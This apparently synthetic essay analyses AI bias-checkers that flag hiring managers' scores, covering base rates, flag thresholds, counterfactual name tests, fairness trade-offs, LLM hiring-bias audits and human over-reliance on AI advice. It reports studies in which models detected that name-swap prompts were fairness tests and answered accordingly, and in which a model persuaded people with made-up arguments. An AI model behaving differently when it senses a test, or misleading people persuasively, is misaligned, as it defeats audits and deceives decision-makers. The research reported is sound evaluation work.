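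Still, a test result is less relevant than a record of a teacher's own grading, since a teacher could have strong associations and grade fairly. It is also harder to dispute, because a teacher can't defend a word-pairing score by pointing to a student's weak essay. The company that Yang and colleagues cite used the same test and saw no change in decisions. Timing might explain the difference, since the Italian teachers got their results just before grading, but the two programmes differed in many other ways.

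### Does an accusation backfire?

Research on confronting prejudice mostly contradicts one reason some people favour showing a manager their record, which is that they expect a direct accusation to make the manager defensive and perhaps more biased. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood et al., 2025) reviewed experiments in which someone told the person responsible for a prejudiced remark or action that they disapproved of it.

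A 2006 study by Czopp, Monteith and Mark measured both anger and later behaviour. Participants made stereotyped guesses about Black people, and someone then confronted them, sometimes with hostility. They felt angry and thought less of the person confronting them, especially if that person was hostile. But they also felt bad about themselves and gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards. This was true whether the confrontation was hostile or mild, and whether the person confronting them was Black or white.

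Simply Psychology's *Does confronting prejudice reduce intergroup bias?* reports that confrontation reduced bias by about half a standard deviation across the studies in the review, a medium-sized effect. The reviewers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but correcting for this did not change their conclusion. UCLA Anderson Review describes three studies in which white participants who were confronted about stereotyping one group later also stereotyped other minorities and women less.

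The anger could still matter in a workplace. Participants in these experiments could walk away from the person who annoyed them, but the manager has to work with the assistant for 200 files and may start dismissing its messages or ask the company to remove it. Kroeper points out in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire* that earlier experiments all took place in settings where most people disapproved of prejudice. A manager whose colleagues share the prejudice might feel less guilt and more irritation. The accusations in the 2006 study also came after an obvious stereotype, whereas the 5 given to applicant 143 is ambiguous, and a manager who had a good reason for it would be right to resent the accusation.

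People can also resent being shown their own record. In the fair machine guidance experiment, 14 of the 50 people who saw only their own percentages objected to the standard behind them. "You interview fewer women" can sound like an accusation even when the assistant presents it as a statistic. The better reasons for showing a record are that it is stronger evidence than one score and may improve many later decisions.

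### Too late for the applicants in the record

A pattern consists of decisions the manager has already made. Suppose the manager rejects people file by file, and the sixteen applicants who lose an interview because of the deduction are spread evenly through the pile. A summary after file 100 would come too late for eight of them. The manager might then treat the other eight fairly, but only because the rejections of the first eight provided the evidence.

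The freight company can avoid most of this harm by having the assistant show the summary before the invitations go out. The manager can then rescore all sixteen files, including applicant 143's, which would take about 80 minutes. The Airbnb and apartment experiments suggest that people will revise existing judgments, although none of those participants had to defend the original ones to an employer.

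A lender who pays out each loan on the day of approval can't wait in the same way, and a manager who fills one post a year may need years to build a useful record. Some decisions can be challenged without a record. An assistant that only reported patterns wouldn't challenge even a reason like "will probably have another baby", and applicant 143 would lose the interview.

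## Can a checker recognise an unfair decision?

A reason like "will probably have another baby" reveals the manager's bias, but few managers would type it. Most unfair scores look more like applicant 143's score of 5, where the reason is poor, two comparisons suggest bias and a third suggests otherwise. The four views differ in how much they depend on the assistant judging such cases correctly.

An assistant that advises once can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because the manager can reject a bad objection in a minute. One that can send the file to a colleague or hold up the invitations needs much better evidence, since its mistakes take up other people's time and can hurt the manager's reputation. The weaker the evidence in a single case, the weaker the argument for intervening in these ways. Routine opposition needs no evidence about any score, while showing managers their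 record needs evidence about many scores together, but not about any one of them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the managers at a large company make 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are unfair. A checker catches 80% of the unfair decisions and wrongly flags 10% of the fair ones. It therefore raises 40 correct flags and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of its flags are right.

That figure is low because there are 19 fair decisions for every unfair one, so even a small error rate on the fair ones produces a lot of false alarms. The flags are still informative. A flagged decision is about six times as likely to be unfair as an average one, and only 10 of the 865 unflagged decisions are unfair.

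The table applies the same checker to groups of managers with different base rates.

| Share of decisions that are unfair | Flags per 1,000 decisions | Correct flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 7% |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| 14% | 198 | 112 | 57% |
| 30% | 310 | 240 | 77% |

At the freight company, 14% of the hiring manager's decisions were unfair, and 60% of the checker's flags were right. That checker was only slightly better than this one, so nearly all of the increase from 30% to 60% came from the manager's higher rate of unfair decisions. To reach 60% when only 5% of decisions are unfair, this checker would have to cut its false-alarm rate on fair decisions from 10% to below 3%.

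Employers seldom know their base rate, and an average can hide large differences. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, analysed experiments in which researchers sent employers invented applications with randomly assigned names. From one experiment, they estimated that about 17% of employers discriminated by race. Most employers barely discriminated and a few did so heavily. If managers vary in the same way, a flag that is probably wrong about one manager could be probably right about another. Using a manager's history would make the checker more accurate, but it would also count past behaviour against the manager in a case that might be fair.

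### When a flag is worth raising

Let p be the probability that a decision is unfair, given everything the checker can see. Let B be the benefit of a correct flag and C the cost of a false one, both compared with staying silent. On average, a flag is worth pB − (1 − p)C. The checker should speak when this is above zero, which means when

p > C / (B + C).

If a correct objection gains 4 points and a false one loses 1, the checker should object when the probability of being correct is above 1/5, or 0.2. The average for the 135 flags is above this, and objecting to all of them produces a net gain of 40 × 4 − 95 × 1 = 65. If a correct escalation also gains 4 points but a false one loses 6, the threshold rises to 6/10, or 0.6, and escalating all 135 decisions on the same evidence produces a net loss of 410. A checker that estimates a separate probability for each decision can do better than either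 policy by objecting to those above 0.2 and considering escalation only for those above 0.6.

Escalating is better than doing nothing once the probability that a score is unfair passes 0.6. But if an objection would correct the score just as well, it is the better choice at any probability, because a false objection does less harm than a false escalation. Escalation becomes worthwhile when an objection has failed, and by then the manager's response has added to the evidence. In the earlier example, only a third of the scores that the manager refused to change were unfair, too few to justify escalating them all. Among those for which the manager gave no job-related reason, 71% were unfair, enough to justify escalation.

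The choice of B and C depends partly on whose interests count, because the applicant gets most of the benefit from a correct flag (B), while the manager bears much of the burden of a false one (C). A manager who could set the ratio might raise C until the assistant rarely flagged anything, so the employer should set it before scoring starts.

The trade-off is not specific to fairness. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces the idea of weighing the value of acting against the cost of interrupting to work by Horvitz in 1999. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use a similar rule for assistants that offer unrequested help with coding, writing and daily life. Their system estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. It speaks when

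p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + p(need) × C(missed help)].

With losses of 1 and 4, the threshold is again 0.2 if the user certainly needs help. If the chance that the user needs help is only 10%, the threshold rises to 0.71.

A bias-checker should decide whether to flag a score based on the probability that the score is unfair, however the manager is likely to react. Predicting whether users will accept a suggestion makes sense for a writing assistant, but it could defeat the purpose of a bias-checker. If a manager rejected every flag about women, the checker would learn to stop raising them.

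Both rules also need calibrated probabilities. Of the scores that the checker gives a 30% chance of being unfair, about 30% should actually be unfair. Fu and colleagues tested several thresholds on a model before and after training it to estimate such probabilities. Before the training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, while one calculated from the costs caught only 39%. Thresholds that varied with the user's need did better than the fixed one only after the training.

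Irrelevant details can move a model's probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. In one task, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points on average, although Jev still almost always chose the safe one. A similar change in wording might determine whether a checker with a threshold of 0.2 objects to applicant 143's score.

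Telling a checker to speak more or less often won't fix poor judgment about when to speak. *HALO* (2026) had human annotators judge whether AI agents were right to step in or hold back. It compared two Qwen models and two Gemini models, and one model intervened more often than the other by 27 percentage points in one pair and 29 in the other. The more active Qwen model made acceptable choices more often than the less active one, but the more active Gemini model made them less often. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking more.

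A checker that is unsure can also ask a question. *Code Review is a Conversation* (Tufano, 2026) proposes that AI code reviewers stay silent about weak concerns, ask when something is uncertain, and escalate decisions that need human authority. If an unnecessary question scores −0.25 and a useful one scores as much as a correct objection, the threshold for asking falls to about 6%. But the manager can dismiss a question more easily than an objection, so a useful question is probably worth less and the threshold should be higher.

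The company could also record the flags that the checker considered but did not raise. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, showed 16 people some of the moments when an assistant had considered helping them explore a data dashboard but stayed silent. Because people could see the reasons, they could disagree with the assistant's silence as well as its interruptions. If applicant 143's score fell just below the threshold, a similar record would let someone at the company question the decision not to raise a flag.

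### One score or a whole record

A manager's record proves more when it covers more decisions. Suppose a manager selects 30% of women and 45% of men. That means 6 women and 9 men if each group has 20 people, but 60 women and 90 men if each has 200.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, assume that both groups really have the same selection rate. The best estimate of that rate is 37.5%, the average of the two. For groups of size n, the typical random variation in the gap, called the standard error, is

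√(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/n).

| | 20 in each group | 200 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Standard error | 15.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.98 | 3.10 |
| How often chance would produce a gap this large | About 1 time in 3 | About 1 time in 500 |

By this measure, the freight company's gap is weak evidence. The manager would interview 28 of 100 women and 36 of 100 men, which fails the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. The company would need about 260 applicants in each group for the same percentage gap to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The assistant has a better case because it can see the two-point deduction in the scores and reasons, and can count the interviews each group loses because of it.

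A strong pattern may still be weak evidence about one person. In the larger example, the manager turns down 140 women, and would have chosen 30 more of them if women were selected at the same rate as men. If the groups are equally qualified and all the errors go against women, about 30 of the 140 rejections were unfair, or 21%. That is barely enough to justify objecting to any one rejection, and far from enough to justify escalating it. The pattern could easily justify an escalation about the manager's whole record, where the question is whether the manager is biased rather than whether a particular woman deserved an interview.

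Kline and Walters ran into the same problem when they considered how a regulator could catch discriminating employers. Four applications per job, two with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, were too few to identify these employers reliably. But at least 85% of the employers who called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating.

By one estimate, a regulator could catch 7–10% of discriminating employers with ten applications per job, while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 employers, the regulator would catch between 12 and 17, wrongly accuse one or two, and miss more than 150. That may be a sensible policy for a regulator whose accusations have serious consequences. A checker that only raises a polite objection can accept more false alarms to miss fewer unfair decisions.

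### Changing only the name

The most direct test for discrimination, called a counterfactual test, is to change the signal of group membership, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. For applicant 143, the assistant would put a man's name on her file and ask what score the manager would have given it. If the answer is 7, her actual score of 5 looks like disparate treatment.

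But the manager can't score her file again without remembering it. The assistant can run the test on a model that copies the manager's scoring, though the result is only as reliable as the copy. The company could also slip invented pairs of applicants into the pile, but each pair would take ten minutes to score, and the manager might resent the deception. People also score inconsistently, so a difference between two scores could be noise, and the company would need many pairs to learn about the manager. Even then, it would not know for certain whether the manager scored applicant 143 unfairly.

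Names can also signal more than sex or race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, points out that names suggest social class and can seem more or less familiar, and that no test based on names can fully separate these effects from race. This makes a biased score harder to explain, although marking someone down for a working-class name would also be unfair.

It is harder to decide what to change along with the name. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a thought experiment about a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected. Working out what would have happened if she were a man might mean imagining a pregnant man, or someone who had lived an entirely different life. If applicant 143 took two years off to have a child, a male version of her might have no career gap. Changing only the name tests how the manager treats men with gaps, while removing the gap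 as well tests whether she is being penalised for something that happens mostly to women.

The first question concerns disparate treatment, and the second is closer to disparate impact. A manager who deducts two points from everyone with an employment gap would pass the first test. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) takes up Kohler-Hausmann's criticism that changing only a group label misses the other traits that go with group membership. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the concern that there may be no firm line between what makes up a person's race, which a test should change, and what is merely linked to it, which a test should hold constant. An employer has to tell the checker whether to change the employment gap along with the group label, even if it hasn't settled the philosophical question.

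Counterfactual tests are easier to run on the checker than on a person, because a model can score the same file twice without remembering the first score, but it may detect that it is being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names. The models declared a tie every time, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood cases. A tie between identical files therefore shows little about how a model treats real applicants. To get around this, the researchers mixed the names among applications of different quality.

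### Fairness measures that can't all hold

Even a checker with perfect information would need to know which measure of fairness to apply, because some measures conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are suited to a job, and a company invites 50 men and 30 women to interview.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees who are suited | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
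| Suited applicants who get an interview | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unsuited applicants who get an interview | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
| All applicants who get an interview | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Invited men and women are equally likely to be suited to the job, and suited men and women have the same chance of being invited to interview. But an unsuited man is more than twice as likely to be invited as an unsuited woman, and the shortlist fails demographic parity, which requires inviting the same proportion of men and women.

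The company can't equalise the first three rows by choosing more carefully, unless it makes no mistakes at all. Let s be the share of a group that is suited, v the share of its interviewees who are suited, and t the share of its suited members who get an interview. The share of its unsuited members who get an interview must then be

[s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If v and t are the same for men and women but s differs, the result must differ too. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2017, in work on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved something similar for risk scores. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same share of suited people or the predictions are perfect.

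A checker that applied every measure of fairness would therefore find something unfair in almost any shortlist. Until the employer picks a measure, the probability that a decision is "unfair" has no clear meaning, and neither does the threshold for challenging it.

Most employers also can't fill in the table, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses this as the selective labels problem. The lending platform that Hu and colleagues studied was a rare exception because it approved everyone for a while, but a freight company is unlikely to hire all 200 applicants to see how they perform.

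### The checker's own bias

The evidence partly supports sceptics who argue that a language model is too biased itself to accuse anyone else of bias, but the model's bias is not always the kind people expect.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to offer applicants a phone interview, using pairs of profiles that differed only in name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. None of the later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Some showed no racial gap, while others favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

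Two audits from 2025 had already found bias in this direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Karvonen and Marks, in which models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points once the prompts included realistic details. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent it. In the other, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning and found that five of seven models favoured women. A checker's explanation for an objection may therefore leave out part of the real cause.

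The results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. The average estimates for the male versions were 1–3% higher, partly because they used words such as "decisive" while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". But in some tests with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate.

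Some recent audits found little evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for racial and gender gaps in hiring, lending and medical decisions, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian castes on four models and found little or no bias. In both studies, the order of the candidates affected comparisons between them. A checker should therefore score each file on its own, or compare each pair in both orders.

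Biases other than race and gender also matter. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing qualified applicants, but 3.6% less likely to call back older ones. An assistant that caught every unfair score given to a woman could still miss unfair scores given to people over 45.

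A checker can also be biased in when it declines to judge. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged how reliable a source was, and some declined to take a position, giving a probability of exactly one half. In smaller OpenAI models, describing the source as Black made this 21 percentage points more likely at a low reasoning setting and 39 points more likely at a high one. If a bias-checker avoided judgment in the same way, it might raise fewer objections on behalf of Black applicants, even though its scores showed no bias against them.

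These audits make it unsafe to assume that a particular checker is fair, though they don't show that every model is biased. The employer has to test the model it will use on the task the model will do. A biased checker could do more harm than one biased manager because it may advise every manager in the company. People also tend to copy biased advice. In an experiment described in *BiasLab* (2026), they chose an AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

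### When a flawed checker still helps

A checker can be useful without being fairer or more accurate than the manager. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the managers made 50 mistakes. The checker made 105, missing 10 unfair decisions and wrongly flagging 95 fair ones. It would be a poor replacement for the managers, but its objections were still worth raising because it caught 40 of the managers' 50 mistakes.

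That works only if the checker's mistakes differ from the managers'. Suppose the checker shares the prejudice behind half of the unfair decisions, and so misses all 25 of them. It catches 80% of the other 25, or 20, and still raises 95 false alarms. Only 17% of its flags are then right, below the threshold for objecting, and the net gain of 65 becomes a net loss of 15.

Some evidence suggests that the checker's mistakes will differ from the human's. Gao and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which American employers favoured white-sounding names, while most later models showed no racial bias or the opposite bias. But the employers' result is an average, and a particular manager may be different. The staff at the lending platform favoured women. Hu and colleagues found that machine-learning programs could reduce that bias, but a language model that also favoured women might not have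 flagged it.

A company could make the problem worse by training a checker to imitate its most experienced managers. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a method of learning from experts in cases where they consistently agree, and tested it on decisions about calls to a child-abuse hotline. They warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether they do.

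Using one language model to check another carries a similar risk. Bone and colleagues found that models' hiring decisions were much more alike after post-training. If the manager had asked a chatbot to suggest the 5, a second chatbot might well agree with the first.

The assistant can rely less on its own, possibly biased, opinion by pointing to facts the manager can check, such as the scores of applicants 22 and 87. But its choice of comparisons can still mislead. An objection that mentioned those two men and left out applicant 61 would be accurate but one-sided.

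## Do people revise the right decisions when an AI objects?

An objection helps applicant 143 only if the manager changes the score when the objection is right, and it can do harm if the manager also accepts it when it is wrong. The earlier examples assumed that the manager accepted three-quarters of the correct objections and a quarter of the false ones. Recent experiments suggest that many people are less discerning, especially when they never find out who was right.

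### How far advice moves people

Psychologists often study advice with a judge-advisor experiment. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Suppose a manager first scores an applicant at 60 out of 100, the adviser suggests 80, and the manager settles on 66. The weight of advice is the distance the manager moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

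(66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.3.

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it completely.

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the judge should move halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People usually move less. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, give the traditional estimate as about 30% of the way. This loses little accuracy, because moving 30% of the way cuts the typical error by 24%, compared with 29% for moving halfway.

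Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger described the habit in 2000, after asking people to guess the years of historical events. They attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own guess but not for the adviser's. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it for a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had made fewer mistakes. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Experts gave the advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate.

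Later reviews suggest that both reactions are real. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) describes a meta-analysis from the MIT Sloan School of Management that attributes the conflict to how capable people think the AI is and whether they think the decision needs attention to an individual's circumstances. People readily trust an AI on stock trends but often prefer a human doctor's diagnosis. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economics experiments and reaches a similar view, that people underuse good AI and rely too much on deficient AI.

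An adviser's reputation also affects how far people revise their decisions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If an employer praises its checker to managers, they will probably accept more of the checker's objections, including mistaken ones.

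These averages don't directly predict who gets an interview, because that depends on a cut-off score. If a manager gives applicant 143 a 5, the assistant suggests a 7, and the manager moves 37% of the way, the applicant's score rises to about 5.7, which is too low for an interview. But an average weight of 0.37 could also mean that 37 managers in 100 adopt the 7 and the other 63 ignore it, which would give her a 37% chance of an interview.

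### Accepting the right objections

Weight of advice measures how much people listen to advice, but not whether their reliance is appropriate, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that reliance is a behavior and differs from trust, which is a feeling. A manager can distrust the checker and still accept its suggestions to save time.

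Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Suppose three managers each receive 40 objections, 24 of them right and 16 false alarms.

| | Correct objections accepted | False alarms accepted | Scores that end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who accepts everything | 24 of 24 | 16 of 16 | 24 of 40 |
| Manager who accepts some of each | 12 of 24 | 4 of 16 | 24 of 40 |
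| Manager who is hard to persuade | 8 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 24 of 40 |

All three are right 60% of the time, but the first needs a reason to doubt the checker, and the third needs better evidence from it. A company that looked only at the last column would treat them the same way.

People can rely on an AI far too much even when their accuracy is perfect, as happened in a study of résumé screening. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 90% figure mentioned earlier, analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States. In each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded decisions that selected him. Participants first chose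 without an AI. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations beside the résumés, some even-handed and some racially biased.

With no AI, participants choosing for well-paid jobs picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates. People also copied milder bias almost exactly. When the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, people did so 75% of the time.

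Every pick the researchers counted was a qualified candidate, so a check on the quality of the interviewees would have found nothing wrong. This also made it easy for the AI to influence people, because an employer choosing between equally good candidates loses nothing by following a recommendation and saves effort. People might resist more if the AI favoured a worse candidate.

A low opinion of the AI gave participants only limited protection from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. So an employer can't assume that a manager who complains about the checker is ignoring it.

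Wilson and colleagues studied an AI that recommended candidates, rather than one that objected to a person's choice. Their participants also showed little racial bias to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether a fair AI would correct a prejudiced manager, but it shows how easily a biased checker could spread its bias.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn from experience which advice to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the advice came from a language model, either in conversation or as a short message, and supported an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the advice supported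 the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched answers.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the model. On the fifth question, it argued against the correct answer that each student had been most confident in, at 95% on average. Some students had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation. Among them, a model that had always been right in those conversations persuaded 67% to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

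People therefore learned to discount a bad model's advice, but only when someone told them the correct answers. They trusted the model at first, and trusted it less only after seeing it fail.

The hiring manager is much more like the students who got no feedback, because nobody will tell the manager whether applicant 143 deserved a 5 or a 7. A poor checker could therefore keep persuading the manager indefinitely.

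Average accuracy hid the problem here too. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one participants felt unsure about, and the model persuaded 79% of them. Their accuracy on that question only fell from 51% to 47%, because the model was right about half the time and its good and bad advice cancelled out.

People's ability to recognise a good argument seems to depend on how much they know. On questions students felt confident about, and without feedback, the model won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. This comparison was exploratory, so the exact figures may not replicate. On questions participants felt unsure about, the model won about 89% of disagreements and was no more likely to win when it was right. Ambiguous scores like applicant 143's may be more like these questions.

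### What a persuasive false alarm costs

These results change the calculation about when to object. The earlier threshold of 0.2 treated a false objection as a minor nuisance, because the manager could reject it in a minute. If the manager accepts it, a fair score becomes an unfair one. Suppose that spoiling a fair score is as bad as leaving an unfair one. Let p be the chance that an objection is right, a the share of correct objections that the manager accepts, and b the share of false ones. Objecting then improves the scores on average only if

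p > b / (a + b).

The table applies this to the freight company's 40 objections, of which 24 were right, and to the large company's 135, of which 40 were right. The last two columns show the number of unfair scores corrected minus the number of fair scores spoiled.

| Objections the manager accepts | Chance of being right needed to break even | Freight company | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of correct ones, 25% of false ones | 25% | +14 | +6 |
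| 81% of correct ones, 48% of false ones | 37% | +12 | −13 |
| 89% of both | 50% | +7 | −49 |

At the freight company, the objections help in every row because most of them are right. At the large company, unfair decisions are rarer and only 30% of objections are right, so they help only if managers are as discerning as those in the first row. A checker can therefore make decisions worse even if it only advises.

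The lower rows may be too pessimistic. Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. A checker that reports the evidence honestly should have more trouble defending a false alarm. But the students risked nothing by disagreeing with the model, while a manager who overrides a bias flag may have to explain that decision to the company's lawyers.

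### Which information corrects a biased belief

A manager can also be biased by a mistaken belief, such as the belief that women with long career gaps do worse work. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models mathematically what happens when such a person sees a machine's prediction.

Suppose the manager believes that men will score 10 points higher than women on a performance test, when the true difference is zero. The machine reports the average result of similar people in the past. If that average mixes men and women, the manager may raise or lower every estimate but has learned nothing about the difference between the groups. The 10-point gap survives. If the machine reports separate averages, the gap in the manager's estimates becomes

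(σ²δ + mτ²Δ) / (σ² + mτ²).

Here δ is the gap the manager initially believed in, Δ is the true gap, and m is the number of people behind each average. The spread of individual results is σ, and τ is the manager's initial uncertainty about each group's average. With δ = 10, Δ = 0, σ = 20 and τ = 10, the gap the manager believes in falls to 5 points after seeing averages based on four people per group, and to 0.9 with 40 people per group.

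An AI that advises a biased person may have to mention sex to correct the bias, even though an AI that makes decisions alone treats men and women more alike if it ignores sex.

In a preliminary study, Gillis and colleagues then asked 1,241 people to estimate how others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, sex and education, along with the average score of earlier test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants' guesses were lower on average for women, although the women had done better. When the average included only people of the test-taker's sex, the gap in guesses disappeared.

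But the gap arose mostly because participants misjudged how education related to maths scores among women, so they don't seem to have been straightforwardly prejudiced. When Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the combined averages already rated them about equally. The separate averages pushed estimates for the women above those for the men.

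The model also assumes that people want to be accurate. If a manager simply prefers men, there is no mistaken belief for better information to correct. This fits what Hu and colleagues found on the lending platform, where evaluators' mistaken beliefs faded with experience but their preference for one group did not.

An employer shouldn't respond by giving the manager separate forecasts for men and women, because scoring an applicant by the average for her sex is itself disparate treatment. The assistant can instead point to particular cases, here applicants 22 and 87, to show the manager how men with the same gap fared without suggesting that sex should affect the score.

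An AI can also warn the manager about bias at the moment of decision. The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues seemed to support this, because people treated the groups more evenly when they saw a chart of the AI's supposed bias. But the experiment measured fairness as the size of the difference between a person's accuracy on two groups, ignoring its direction. Someone who judges only four people from each group is likely to show a sizeable difference by chance, and that chance difference shrinks as the number of decisions grows. Participants made the fewest decisions when working alone and the most with the chart, so they could have appeared fairer with the chart even if it had no effect.

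| | Decisions per person | Average gap expected from luck alone | Average gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 8 | About 27 points | 24–27 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | About 20 points | 17 points |
| With recommendations and the bias chart | 32 | About 14 points | 11 points |

The figures for luck assume that people with no bias are right 60% of the time, which was roughly the participants' accuracy. Luck could therefore account for the whole improvement. This comparison suggests that the unequal numbers mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not. Overall accuracy did not change, and people's agreement with the AI did not change significantly. The experiment is weak evidence that warnings make people fairer.

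### Verdicts, reasons and questions

The simplest objection is a bare verdict, such as "This should be a 7." In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues compared one-line verdicts, which gave no reason, with conversations. On the final question, where the advice was always wrong, the verdicts persuaded 17% of people and the conversations persuaded 42%.

People couldn't tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, which weakens the apparent case for verdicts. On the earlier questions, without feedback, they accepted 25% of correct verdicts and 32% of wrong ones. Conversation was more persuasive even when the model was wrong, but the gain was larger when it was right (81% against 48%, as reported above). Reasons give the manager something to check, though a fluent model can also embellish them.

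An objection is most likely to help when the manager can verify the reasons for it without trusting the assistant. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which an AI's explanations made people accept both correct and incorrect answers more often, while links to sources helped people reject incorrect ones. For applicant 143, a link to the files of applicants 22, 87 and 61 is the equivalent of a source, while a paragraph on why career gaps shouldn't matter is closer to an explanation.

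The assistant could also say how sure it is. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) points out that deciding whether to follow or override a model is a judgment about probabilities. In the experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw only its verdicts, some saw probabilities that matched its accuracy, and some saw more cautious probabilities. When they later worked alone, the group shown the more cautious probabilities had become better at matching their confidence to their accuracy, while the other two groups stayed overconfident. A checker that says "probably too low" may therefore teach a manager more about uncertainty than one that says "wrong", though nobody has tested this on hiring.

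Some kinds of questions make people less careful, even though questions seem gentler than verdicts or reasons. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip, each with a list of firm requirements. An assistant then proposed a plan, but for half the participants it first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person saw broke one of the requirements.

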